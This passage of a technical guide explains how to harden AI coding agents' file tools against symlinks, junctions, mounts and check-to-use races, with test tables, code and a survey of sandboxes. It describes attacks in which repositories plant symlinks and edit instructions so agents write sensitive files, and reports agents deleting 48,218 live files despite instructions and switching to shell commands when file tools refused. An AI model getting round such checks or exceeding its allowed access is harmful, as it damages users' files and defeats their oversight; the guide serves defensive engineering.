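Ana can test the function in a temporary copy of her project that contains `notes.txt`, an empty directory called `build`, and four links:

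```text
link      ->  /srv/shared/cache      an existing directory outside
latest    ->  build                  a directory inside
pending   ->  /srv/shared/new.txt    a missing file outside
loop      ->  loop                   itself
```

The expected results are for Linux and for a tool that may create files.

| Path | Expected result | What the test covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `notes.txt` | Accept | An ordinary file |
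| `/home/ana/project/notes.txt` | Accept | An absolute path inside |
| `build/../notes.txt` | Accept | `..` after an ordinary directory |
| `..notes` | Accept | Dots that are part of a name |
| `latest/log.txt` | Accept, as `build/log.txt` | A link that stays inside |
| `reports/2026/october.txt` | Accept | Several missing components |
| `/home/ana/project-secrets/plan.txt` | Reject | A similar directory name |
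| `../client-site` | Reject | `..` that leads outside |
| `link/report.txt` | Reject | A link that leads outside |
| `link/../notes.txt` | Reject | `..` after such a link |
| `link/new.txt` | Reject | A new file in a linked directory |
| `pending` | Reject | A link to a missing file |
| `drafts/../notes.txt` | Reject | `..` after a missing directory |
| `loop` | Reject | A link that never ends |
| `notes.txt/new` | Reject | A file used as a directory |
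| An empty path, or one with a null byte | Reject | Malformed text |

The accepted paths are as important as the rejected ones, because a function that rejects everything would pass every test that expects a rejection. `..notes` catches code that uses a common shortcut, computing the path relative to the workspace and rejecting it if it starts with two dots, which would wrongly reject this name. `.` should pass the workspace check because it refers to the workspace itself, but the rule for protected directories should stop `delete_files` from deleting it.

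Ana should run the list a second time with a workspace path that is itself a link. The absolute paths need to use the new location, but all the results should stay the same. She could also add links that point to other links, as Glama's *Security Regression Tests* does for another server. On a Mac, the function may reject a path with different capitalization, which is inconvenient but safe.

No test of this kind can cover hard links. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, and unlike a symbolic link, it doesn't store a path that a program could follow. If a file has one name inside the workspace and another outside, both are equally canonical. GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could reach outside files this way when its workspace restriction, which is off by default, was on. The operating system records how many names a file has, so a tool could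 refuse to write to any file with more than one. But some package managers use hard links to save disk space, and the rule would block thousands of harmless files in a project that uses one of them.

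## Links in approval prompts and recursive deletion

A tool can compute a canonical path correctly and still mislead its user if the approval prompt shows only the path from the call. Suppose `settings.json` in Ana's project is a link to `/home/ana/.zshrc`, a file of commands that her shell runs whenever she opens a terminal. When the model calls the tool to edit `settings.json`, the prompt shows only that name, and Ana approves a change to `.zshrc` without knowing it.

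When a tool recursively deletes a directory that contains a link, it should remove the link and leave its destination alone. If the tool's code doesn't detect the link, the tool follows it and deletes the files at the destination.

### Six assistants and one link

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes how six coding assistants handled a link like Ana's. Wiz's researchers made a repository in which `project_settings.json` was a link to a sensitive file in the user's home directory, and included instructions for the agent to edit `project_settings.json`. All six assistants wrote to the sensitive file, and not all of them asked first.

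| Assistant | What the user saw | When the file changed | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augment | Nothing | At once | Acknowledged the report, no fix by 8 July |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button | Before the button appeared | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | Acknowledged the report, no fix by 8 July |
| Cursor | The proposed change, under the link's name | After approval | Fixed in version 3.0 |
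| Google Antigravity | A permission prompt with the link's path | After approval | Fixed on 22 May |
| Claude Code | A permission prompt with the link's name | After approval | Rejected the report, but the terminal version now warns |

The last three assistants asked in time, but their prompts named the wrong file. Amazon Q and Windsurf asked too late, which a more accurate prompt would not have fixed. Undoing a change restores the file, but another program may already have used the changed version. If Ana opened a terminal before clicking Reject, her shell would already have run the new commands. Augment also followed links to read files without asking, and repeated the contents of a fake credentials file in the chat.

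Some of the models had identified the problem in their reasoning. Claude Code's reasoning correctly described `project_settings.json` as a shell configuration file, but the approval prompt still read, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" A harness typically builds its prompt from the path in the tool call, so what the model wrote in its reasoning doesn't reach the user. The harness can look up the link's destination itself, which is more reliable than depending on the model to report it.

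Maor Dokhanian of Wiz suggested in IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* that vendors racing each other overlook basic issues. That may be true, since this kind of fault is decades old. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that another company, Adversa AI, had found the same pattern in May in six agents, including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. In July there was no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

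Amazon's fix installs automatically for most users. Anyone whose network blocks the update has to install it by hand, because AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists no workaround. NIST's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, the official record of the Cursor flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The record doesn't quite match Wiz's account, because Wiz describes a user who clicks Accept, while the record describes the unapproved writes covered in the previous section. According to The Hacker News, Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and a second team, so the record probably covers two findings.

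### What the prompt should show

Wiz recommends that vendors resolve links before they show a prompt, warn the user if the destination is outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user has approved. For Ana's file, the prompt could look like this:

```text
Edit a file OUTSIDE the workspace?

Requested:   /home/ana/project/settings.json   (a link)
Will change: /home/ana/.zshrc

[Allow this edit once]   [Reject]
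```

The harness should show both paths. Ana recognises the first from her project, and the second is the one that matters. The steps behind the prompt are short:

```text
real = canonical path of the requested file

if real is outside the workspace:
    ask about this one edit, showing both paths
else if no earlier approval covers real:
    ask, showing real

if the user or an earlier approval allows the edit:
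    write to real
```

An earlier approval must not cover a destination outside the workspace. Claude Code lets users approve file edits for the rest of a session, and users who do so are presumably thinking of the project's own files. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that Claude Code offers such lasting approvals only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. By the same reasoning, a prompt for a single edit should at least show which file will change.

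If an agent never needs to edit anything outside the workspace, refusing such edits is better than asking for approval. The `locate` function from the previous section already refuses them. Even a correct approval prompt only helps if somebody reads it, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through.

Rules that deny access to particular files also need to be checked against the canonical path. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), Claude Code did not strictly enforce such rules when it reached a file through a link, so it could read files that the user had explicitly denied. A tool is safest if it checks both the requested path and the canonical one, and refuses access if either matches a rule.

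### The dispute over approval

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a directory before a session starts. In Wiz's test, the user had confirmed this and then approved the edit, so Anthropic regarded the decision as the user's own. Wiz replied that consent needs accurate information, and that a user who sees `project_settings.json` can't make a meaningful decision about a file somewhere else.

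Anthropic's argument has merit. A vendor has to limit which threats it defends against, and a malicious repository has many other ways to do harm once the user trusts it. Its tests, build scripts and package installation can all run code under the user's account, and an accurate file name in a prompt stops none of that.

But if trusting the directory covered everything its links lead to, Claude Code would have no reason to ask about the edit. Since it does ask, the user's answer should depend on what the edit will do. Showing an accurate path is also easier than defending against malicious build scripts.

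Anthropic treats a write through a link as a vulnerability if there is no prompt. It fixed a flaw, listed by GitLab, in which a sandboxed command could create a link and Claude Code's own process, which ran outside the sandbox, then wrote through it without prompting the user.

Anthropic also added a warning about links, but the accounts of when are hard to reconcile. Wiz sent its report on 14 February 2026. In July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had already shipped the warning on 5 February, in version 2.1.32, as routine hardening. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected and says the warning is in versions from 2.1.173 onward. The early warning may have missed the kind of link that Wiz used, but neither company has explained the difference.

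The dispute came up again in November over Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code, which has more than 30 million installs. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송태섭, 2026) reports that, according to a security researcher, version 2.1.322 still showed only the link's path. In the researcher's test, the extension asked to write `test.txt` in `./helpdocs`, a link to a directory outside the workspace. The terminal version would have shown the real destination. Anthropic again closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability, and reportedly answered that the prompt is a sufficient safeguard and that the details in it are not part of the security control.

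That is hard to defend, because users can't judge a request if the prompt lacks correct details. The researcher also gave two reasons why a trusted directory may not stay trustworthy. Git can store symbolic links, so if an attacker adds one through a colleague's stolen account, Ana receives it with her next update. And in some permission modes the extension can rename files in the workspace without the user's approval, so an agent could give a link a name similar to one the user knows. Until Anthropic changes the extension, users can run `realpath` on the path in the prompt and reject the request if the result is an unexpected location.

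### Removing a link or going through it

The tool needs the canonical path for edits, but using it for deletions can remove the wrong thing. In the test project from the previous section, `latest` is a link to the directory `build`. If the model calls the tool to delete `latest`, `locate` returns `/home/ana/project/build`, and a tool that deletes this path destroys the build directory and leaves a broken link. If the model calls the tool to delete `link`, which points outside the project, `locate` rejects the path, although removing that link would do no harm.

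A deletion tool should therefore resolve the directory that contains the entry, but not the entry itself:

```text
requested        latest
its directory    /home/ana/project     resolved and checked
entry to delete  /home/ana/project/latest     the link, not build
```

A shell command that deletes a link can do either thing, depending on small differences in how the model writes it:

| Command | What it deletes |
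| --- | --- |
| `rm latest` | The link |
| `rm -r latest` | The link |
| `rm -r latest/` | On Linux, it can delete everything in `build` and then fail to remove the link |
| `rm -r latest/*` | Everything in `build` except hidden files |

The slash in the third command makes the operating system follow the link. Many shells add this slash when a user completes a directory name with Tab, and a model may reproduce this pattern.

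A recursive deletion has to make the same decision for every entry it finds. Checking only the path in the tool call isn't enough, because an ordinary directory inside the workspace can contain links that lead outside the workspace.

### Symbolic links, junctions and mounts

Three common mechanisms can make a directory's contents appear in a second place.

| | Symbolic link | Junction | Mount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
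| Where it exists | Linux, macOS, Windows | Windows | Linux, macOS, Windows |
| What it can lead to | A file or a directory | A directory on a local disk | Another disk, or on Linux any directory |
| Who can normally create it | Any user; on Windows, an administrator or a user in developer mode | Any user | An administrator |
| Does a canonical path reveal it? | Yes | Yes, in current Python | Not on Linux or macOS |
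| How to remove it safely | Delete the entry | Delete the entry | Unmount it first |

Junctions are common on Windows because creating them doesn't require special rights. Package managers and build scripts use them where they would use symbolic links on Linux.

On Linux, resolving a path doesn't reveal where a mounted directory's files are stored. If an administrator mounts `/srv/shared/cache` at `/home/ana/project/data`, `data` looks like an ordinary directory and its canonical path stays inside the workspace. Recursively deleting `data` empties the shared cache and then fails, because the system won't remove a directory in use as a mount point. Development containers often mount the user's real project into an isolated system in the same way, so deleting "the container's copy" deletes the original.

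### The deletion of 48,218 live files

The developer who lost files through junctions in September 2026 had asked Claude Code to repair programs for analysing historical stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. TechRadar relays the story from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and nobody has confirmed it independently.

Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last had to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 junctions, all leading back to the live files. When the agent cleaned up the old environment, the deletion followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes. About 7,300 of those files were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live.

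The deletion also destroyed the store where Git keeps the contents of every saved version. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. A copy on another computer would have limited the loss, and commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for not having one, but its absence didn't cause the deletion. The instruction to leave the originals alone was clear, but it had no effect on how the deletion treated a junction.

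Anthropic had already fixed a similar fault in its own code. Claude Code can create extra working copies of a Git repository, called worktrees, and delete them later. In the July release notes for version 2.1.205, Anthropic reported fixing worktree removal on Windows, which had deleted files outside a worktree that contained a junction or a link to a directory. That fix could not protect the developer in September if the agent wrote its own cleanup commands, as it seems to have done.

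Path rules might not have helped either. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's rules for reading and editing files don't apply to a Python or Node script that opens files itself. A limit like `max_files` would have stopped the deletion only if the tool counted files the same way it deleted them. A count that skipped the junctions would have returned about 7,300 files, the number the developer expected.

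### Why a link test misses a junction

TechRadar does not identify the command that the agent ran, but a few lines of plausible Python would have the same effect:

```python
import os

def clear(directory):
    for entry in os.scandir(directory):
        if os.path.islink(entry):
            os.unlink(entry)
        elif os.path.isdir(entry):
            clear(entry)
            os.rmdir(entry)
        else:
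            os.unlink(entry)
```

This code handles symbolic links correctly on Linux. Windows, however, gives junctions and symbolic links different type codes, and `islink` checks only for the symbolic link code. For a junction, `islink` returns false and `isdir` returns true, so the function empties the directory the junction points to, and `rmdir` then removes the junction.

| Entry | `islink` | `isjunction` | `isdir` |
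| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary directory | False | False | True |
| Symbolic link to a directory | True | False | True |
| Junction | False | True | True |
| Mounted directory on Linux | False | False | True |

Python 3.12 added `os.path.isjunction` for this purpose. On Linux and macOS it always returns false, so the same code can call it on every system. Changing the first condition to `os.path.islink(entry) or os.path.isjunction(entry)` fixes the function, because `os.unlink` removes a junction without changing its destination.

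Using Python's own `shutil.rmtree` is simpler than writing such a function. It removes symbolic links and junctions inside a directory without following them, and it raises an error if the directory it is given is itself a link. In Python versions earlier than 3.8, it deleted the contents of a junction's destination before removing the junction.

`rmtree` does go into mounted directories, so Ana's tool has to look for those separately:

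```python
import os
import shutil
from pathlib import Path

def delete_entry(text):
    requested = Path(text)
    if requested.name in ("", ".."):
        raise ValueError("name the file or directory to delete")

    # Resolve the containing directory, but not the entry itself.
    entry = locate(str(requested.parent)) / requested.name
    refuse_protected(entry)

    is_link = os.path.islink(entry) or os.path.isjunction(entry)
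    if is_link or not entry.is_dir():
        os.unlink(entry)
        return

    for folder, _, _ in os.walk(entry):
        if os.path.ismount(folder):
            raise ValueError(f"{folder} is a mount. No files were deleted.")
    shutil.rmtree(entry)
```

`Path` drops a trailing slash, so `latest/` and `latest` both delete only the link. The function leaves out the `recursive`, `dry_run` and `max_files` options, which would go before the last line. `ismount` detects another mounted disk, but it can miss a directory mounted from elsewhere on the same disk. On Linux, a stricter tool could check the directory against `/proc/self/mountinfo`, which lists every mount.

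To test the function on Windows, Ana can put one file in a temporary directory, create a junction to that directory inside a second temporary directory, and use the function to delete the second directory. The junction should then be gone and the file should still be there. She should run the same test on any cleanup script the agent writes.

### Which links to allow

A workspace needs a policy on links for its reading and editing tools. The strictest is to refuse any path that passes through a link. A more permissive one is to follow links that stay inside the workspace, as `locate` does. Ana can also list directories outside the workspace that links may lead to. Each choice affects some ordinary projects:

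| Project | Refuse all links | Allow links that stay inside | Allow listed exceptions too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript project that uses the package manager pnpm, with links among its installed packages | Can't read most packages | Works | Works |
| Repository with several npm packages that link to each other | Can't read linked packages | Works if the workspace is the whole repository | Works |
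| Python virtual environment, whose interpreter is usually a link to the system's copy | Can't open the interpreter | Can't open the interpreter | Works |
| Project built with Bazel, which keeps its output in the user's cache directory | Can't read build output | Can't read build output | Works |
| Research project with its data on a second disk | Can't read the data | Can't read the data | Works |

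Refusing all links is reasonable for a folder of documents, but it would make an agent nearly useless in many JavaScript projects. For code, the best default is to allow links that stay inside the project folder. This breaks less than you might expect from the table, because the policy applies only to the file tools. An agent can still run the Python interpreter through the shell, and it rarely needs to open it as a file.

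Links inside the workspace can still surprise a user. In a repository with several packages, editing `node_modules/utils/index.js` may change `packages/utils/index.js`, the source that every other package depends on. An agent's edit intended for a disposable installed copy then changes the team's own code. The prompt should show the canonical path here as well.

A list of exceptions takes some upkeep. Bazel's cache path contains the user's name and a code derived from the project's location, so Ana's entry won't work for her colleagues. Most exceptions need only read access, because the agent has to read build output and research data but seldom has a good reason to write through those links. Separate permissions for reading and writing make the list only slightly harder to maintain.

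The list of exceptions should contain link destinations rather than link names, since an agent could replace a familiar link with one that leads elsewhere. It also has to be stored outside the workspace, in the harness's own settings. Otherwise a repository could include its own exceptions, or the agent could add one.

For a repository she doesn't know, Ana can tell Git not to create links at all:

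```bash
git clone -c core.symlinks=false <address>
```

Git then writes each link as a small text file containing the destination path, so an edit to `project_settings.json` would change only that text file. Projects that rely on links in the repository won't build properly, and an installation script can still create new links later, but the setting is good for a first look at somebody else's code.

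## Changes between check and use, and enforcement by the operating system

An installation script can create a link after Git has cloned a repository, or after a tool has checked a path. The canonical path that `locate` returns is only text, so the operating system resolves it again from the beginning when the tool opens the file. Any directory in the path may have changed since the check.

Suppose the model calls `write_file` to save `reports/october.txt`, and the harness asks Ana for approval:

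| Time | Harness | Another process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | Resolves the path to `/home/ana/project/reports/october.txt` and accepts it | |
| 10:00:01 | Shows Ana the canonical path | |
| 10:00:20 | | Moves `reports` away and puts a link to `/srv/shared/reports` in its place |
| 10:00:45 | Receives Ana's approval and opens the path | |
| 10:00:45 | Overwrites `/srv/shared/reports/october.txt` | |

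The prompt was accurate when Ana read it. If the harness checks the path again after her approval, the gap between check and use shrinks from 45 seconds to well under a millisecond, but it doesn't disappear. Every function that returns a path, including `safe_join`, leaves this gap.

### When the gap matters

An accident can happen only if another process rearranges directories between the check and the write. This is unlikely when the two are a few microseconds apart, but more plausible when the tool is waiting for an answer to a prompt. One of two agents working in the same project might move a data directory to another disk and leave a link in its place. A package manager running in the background might replace an installed package with a link, or a build script might switch to a Git branch in which `reports` is a link. None of the accidental deletions described so far happened this way.

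An attacker's program can swap a directory and a link thousands of times until one swap falls into the gap between check and use. The program might be a dependency's build script that keeps running after the build. A script with all of Ana's rights can write to `/srv/shared` directly, so the gap is useful to an attacker mainly when the file tool may write to more places than the script. This is common in harnesses that confine shell commands but run their own file tools without limits. Anthropic fixed a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, where a sandboxed command made a link and the unconfined main process wrote through it.

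### Resolving and opening in one step

The fix is to keep the directory open instead of looking it up again by name. When a program opens a directory, the operating system gives the program a descriptor, a number that refers to the directory itself. If another process renames the directory or puts a link in its place, the descriptor still refers to the original. The program can then open a file relative to that descriptor and use the resulting file descriptor for all later operations on the file. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains that this works because the program never uses the path again after opening the file.

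Linux has had a system call for this since version 5.6. *openat2(2)*, its manual page, describes a set of flags that restrict how the kernel, the core of the operating system, resolves a path:

- `RESOLVE_BENEATH` refuses to open anything outside the starting directory. It also refuses every absolute path and every link that holds one, even if they lead back inside.
- `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the starting directory as the root of the file system, so an absolute link starts from there and `..` can't go above it.
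- `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` refuses a symbolic link anywhere in the path.

The older flag `O_NOFOLLOW` refuses a link only in the last component. The differences show up in the test project from the containment section, where `latest` is a link to `build`, `link` leads to `/srv/shared/cache`, and `pending` leads to a missing file outside. All the paths start from the workspace, and each column shows one flag used alone:

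| Path | `O_NOFOLLOW` | `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `latest/log.txt` | Opens it | Refuses | Opens it | Opens it |
| `link/report.txt` | Opens the outside file | Refuses | Refuses | Looks for `srv/shared/cache/report.txt` in the workspace |
| `pending` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Looks for `srv/shared/new.txt` in the workspace |
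| `../client-site/index.html` | Opens the outside file | Opens the outside file | Refuses | Looks for `client-site/index.html` in the workspace |

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` is the best choice for an agent's file tool. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` protects files outside the directory equally well, but it can change one target into another without returning an error, which the rest of Ana's checks are meant to prevent. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` suits an unpacked container image, whose absolute links should start from the image's own root.

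A short C function is enough to use the call:

```c
int open_in_workspace(int workspace, const char *path)
{
    struct open_how how = {
        .flags = O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_CLOEXEC,
        .mode = 0644,
        .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS,
    };
    return syscall(SYS_openat2, workspace, path, &how, sizeof(how));
}
```

`workspace` is a descriptor that the program opened when it started. `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` blocks some special links under `/proc` that can lead out of a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks them too, but the manual recommends setting both flags because this behavior may change.

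A path with `..` can also escape the workspace while the kernel is following it. For example, `a/b/../../notes.txt` normally leads to `notes.txt` in the workspace. But if another process moves `b` from `a` to the top level of the workspace just after the kernel has entered `b`, the two `..` steps lead to the workspace and then to `/home/ana`. When the kernel can't rule out such an escape, `openat2` returns the error `EAGAIN`, and the tool can try again. A path that does lead outside produces `EXDEV`, which the tool should translate into a message the model can act on.

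The older call `openat` ignores unknown flags, while `openat2` returns an error for them. If the kernel ignored `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, it would open the file without the restriction. Ana made `delete_files` reject unknown fields for a similar reason.

### The same repair in Go, Rust and Python

Few tool developers write C. Go has offered the repair in its standard library since version 1.24, through a type called `os.Root`:

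```go
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/home/ana/project")
if err != nil {
    return err
}
defer root.Close()

file, err := root.Create("reports/october.txt")
```

If `reports` has become a link to a directory outside the root, `Create` returns an error. Links to locations inside the root still work. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, recommends `os.Root` for almost any code that joins a fixed directory to a file name supplied from elsewhere, as most file tools for agents do. The first version had no function for renaming a file. `os.Root` is also slow on paths with many components, but the delay is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a tool call.

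The protection depends on the platform:

| Platform | How `os.Root` works there | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linux and macOS | Opens files relative to a directory descriptor | Mounts |
| Windows | Holds the directory open, so nobody can rename or delete it, and refuses device names such as `COM1` | The post names no gap |
| WASI, a system interface for WebAssembly programs | Uses WASI's own file functions | Whatever the particular WASI implementation leaves open |
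| Go compiled to JavaScript | Uses Node's file functions | The check-to-use gap |
| Plan 9 | Checks the path as text | Renaming the root directory, though Plan 9 has no symbolic links |

Node's file functions have no equivalent of `openat`, and many MCP servers run on Node, including Anthropic's Filesystem server. Their developers can resolve paths correctly, but they can't close the gap between check and use without a component in another language or help from the operating system.

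Rust's standard library has no such type. A commenter in freddyb's forum thread *Traversal-resistant file APIs* calls cap-std the most popular package for the purpose. It replaces Rust's ordinary file functions with methods of a `Dir` object, which can open only what is inside that directory. This protects against a bad path, but not against hostile Rust code, which can still call the ordinary functions.

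Ana's tools are in Python, which can open a file relative to a descriptor but has no option to keep the path beneath it. She can use the fact that a canonical path contains no links. If her code finds one when it opens the path, something has changed since the check:

```python
ROOT = os.open(WORKSPACE, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY)

def open_parent(target):
    directory = os.dup(ROOT)
    for name in target.parent.relative_to(WORKSPACE).parts:
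        try:
            inner = os.open(
                name,
                os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY | os.O_NOFOLLOW,
                dir_fd=directory,
            )
        finally:
            os.close(directory)
        directory = inner
    return directory

target = locate("reports/october.txt")
parent = open_parent(target)
file = os.open(
    target.name,
    os.O_WRONLY | os.O_CREAT | os.O_TRUNC | os.O_NOFOLLOW,
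    0o644,
    dir_fd=parent,
)
```

`open_parent` opens one directory at a time. `O_NOFOLLOW` applies only to the last component of a path, but each path opened here has just one component, so the function never follows a link. In the timeline above, it would stop at `reports` with an error. `latest/log.txt` still works because `locate` has already resolved it to `build/log.txt`.

`delete_entry` needs the same change. Python's `os.unlink` accepts `dir_fd`, as does `shutil.rmtree` since version 3.11, so the function can delete an entry relative to the open parent directory. None of this works on Windows, where Python doesn't support `dir_fd`.

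### Why hard links and mounts still pass

Suppose `/home/ana/project/notes.txt` and `/home/ana/private.txt` are hard links to the same file. Resolving the path to `notes.txt` stays inside the workspace and involves no symbolic link, so `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `os.Root` allow the file to be opened.

Deleting `notes.txt` does no harm, since it removes only that name, but editing it in place also changes `private.txt`. A tool can avoid this by writing the new text to a temporary file in the same directory and renaming that file to `notes.txt`. The name in the workspace then refers to the new file, and `private.txt` keeps the old contents. The tool has to copy the permissions, but unlike a ban on files with several names, this method doesn't block projects whose package manager relies on hard links.

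Mounts also get past both, because the kernel treats a mounted directory as part of the workspace. Neil explains that `os.Root` deliberately allows mounts. It defends against things that ordinary users can create, such as symbolic links, but not against things that only an administrator can create.

On Linux, the `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` flag prevents path resolution from crossing a mount. The manual advises developers to let users turn it off, because mounts are widespread. For example, many development containers keep `node_modules` on a separate mount, so a tool using this flag couldn't read any package installed there. The flag is a sensible default for `delete_files`, but a tool that reads files can usually omit it.

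### Commands that never reach the file tool

All these checks are in the code of Ana's file tools. If the model writes a script called `clean.py` that contains `shutil.rmtree("/home/ana/client-site")`, the file tool treats it as any other new text file inside the workspace. If the model then runs `python clean.py` through the shell tool, Python deletes the directory without calling `locate`, `delete_entry` or any of Ana's other code.

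*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 77 of them, an agent used a shell command that the harness's rules for its own file tools didn't cover. For instance, an agent that couldn't read a file with the reading tool used `cat`, and one that couldn't delete a file used `rm`. In another 52, a filter on the text of commands failed, often because many different commands have the same effect. Blocking `rm` doesn't block `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`. An earlier draft by Zhong and colleagues attributed 65% of all the damage to shell commands. Because people post about disasters rather than uneventful sessions, these reports illustrate how agents misuse files but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

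A sandbox also restricts scripts. In an article about Codex on Windows, OpenAI describes how the operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, and every process the command starts inherits them. `clean.py` would then fail with a permission error, as would any program it started. The operating system checks permissions at the moment of the write, so an attacker can't get around the check by replacing a directory with a link beforehand.

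### The Codex sandbox

OpenAI published the most detailed account of its sandbox in November 2026. In a project that uses Git, the built-in profile `:workspace` has these defaults:

| Access | Default | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | Inside the workspace, except `.git` and `.codex` | Commands can't update files elsewhere without permission |
| Reading | Anything the user can read | A command can read a file of passwords or keys |
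| Network | None | Commands can't download dependencies |

OpenAI's *Permissions* says that commands may also write to the system's temporary directories. It lists a read-only profile and another, `:danger-full-access`, that removes the restrictions.

The two directories are protected, even though they are inside the workspace, because other programs act on their contents. `.codex/config.toml` holds the agent's own settings, and `.git/hooks` holds scripts that Git runs at certain moments. If Ana runs Git, those scripts run outside the sandbox. The protection also means that `git commit` needs extra permission, because it writes to `.git`.

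OpenAI says the reading rule is generous because compilers and build tools need files from all over the disk. The network rule partly offsets the risk, because a command that reads a key can't upload it. But if Ana turns on the network so that the agent can install packages, a command could send away any secret it can read. As a middle option, OpenAI offers a list of permitted and forbidden domains that also applies to scripts and the processes they start.

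Codex enforces the limits differently on each operating system. On macOS, it writes a policy for Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, each time it runs a command (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*). The policy forbids everything by default, then permits reading, then permits writing in the project, and finally withdraws write permission for the protected directories.

On Linux, Codex uses a program called bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the file system built from layers of mounts:

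```text
/                            read-only
/home/ana/project            writable
/home/ana/project/.git       read-only
/home/ana/project/.codex     read-only
```

A command can't use a link in the project to write to `/srv/shared`, because `/srv/shared` is read-only whichever path the command takes. If `.codex` doesn't exist yet, Codex puts an unusable placeholder at that name so that a command can't create the directory. A second mechanism, seccomp, blocks the system calls that open network connections. A year earlier, Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described file restrictions based on the Linux feature Landlock instead, so older accounts of the Linux version are out of date.

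The layers also limit hard links. Linux does not allow hard links from one mount to another, so a sandboxed command can't create a link in the workspace to a file outside it. A hard link that existed before the sandbox started still works.

Windows has no single feature that does all this. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) describes how OpenAI combined several. Codex starts a command with a set of credentials called a write-restricted token. Windows then allows the command to write to a file only if both the user and a special identity that OpenAI created for the sandbox have permission. Codex gives that identity permission only for the directories in which the agent may write.

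### What the sandbox doesn't stop

In OpenAI's example of remaining harm, an agent could put malicious code into `node_modules/prettier`, the local copy of Prettier, a program that formats source code. Git usually ignores `node_modules`, so the change might not show up among the modified files. If Ana's editor runs Prettier whenever she saves a file, her next save runs the malicious code outside the sandbox with all her permissions.

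Accidents can also happen inside the boundary. If the agent runs `rm -rf ~/`, as in the December 2025 accident, the sandbox protects the rest of Ana's home directory, but her workspace is also in that directory, so `rm` would delete everything in the project except `.git` and `.codex`. She could restore what she had committed but would lose the rest.

A larger writable area exposes more files to accidental deletion. In a sample of the configuration for its own staff, OpenAI adds the whole directory `~/development` to the places where Codex may write. This avoids many permission requests, but it also lets an agent working on one project delete any other project in that directory. The same configuration forbids full access, which is a better setting to copy.

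Many sandboxes also allow commands to run outside them. When a command fails because of the restrictions, Codex can ask the user whether to run it again without them. The decision then depends on an approval prompt, which has the weaknesses described earlier. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't fit the work. In some, the sandbox blocked test suites or builds, and repeated requests to leave it led users to switch it off.

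### Claude Code and other harnesses

Claude Code also has a sandbox, but when Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses in spring 2026, users had to turn it on. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, as Codex now does, so the default is a bigger difference than the mechanism. The comparison also shows how poorly the rules for file tools and shell commands matched:

| Harness | File tools outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
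| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Ask the user | Optional |
| Codex | Ask before reading, refuse to write | On, with an offer to rerun outside |
| OpenCode | Ask the user | None |
| Gemini CLI | Refuse | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | On, with an offer to rerun outside |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuse | Optional |

Gemini CLI and Copilot had the strictest file tools, but by default their shell commands ran with all the user's permissions. A user who saw a file tool refuse a path might reasonably have thought the agent couldn't reach it. Anyone who relies on Claude Code's path rules should also turn on the sandbox.

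A sandbox can also be a separate system. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes from Prime Radiant that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a small Linux environment. The environment contains only the folders the user has chosen and can reach only permitted hosts. Commands therefore can't read Ana's keys, which is stricter than Codex's default. OpenAI decided against containers and virtual machines because many developers' tools and settings exist only on their own laptops, and reproducing them takes work. Ana would have to reinstall her compilers in the Linux environment, which is probably worthwhile for a repository she doesn't trust but tedious for one she works on every day.

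### Staging changes before they take effect

All of these boundaries let the agent act freely inside the workspace. Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could identify harm, 42% involved files outside the project, which leaves more than half with damage inside it. If the model deletes `src` instead of the build cache, neither the earlier checks nor the sandbox will stop it.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for such cases. It sits between all of the agent's commands and the computer's ordinary file system. When a command changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store. If a command deletes `src`, YoloFS records that `src` is absent, so the agent sees a project without it while the real directory stays on the disk. The agent can't commit these changes itself. At the end of the session, Ana reviews a list of them and commits or discards them.

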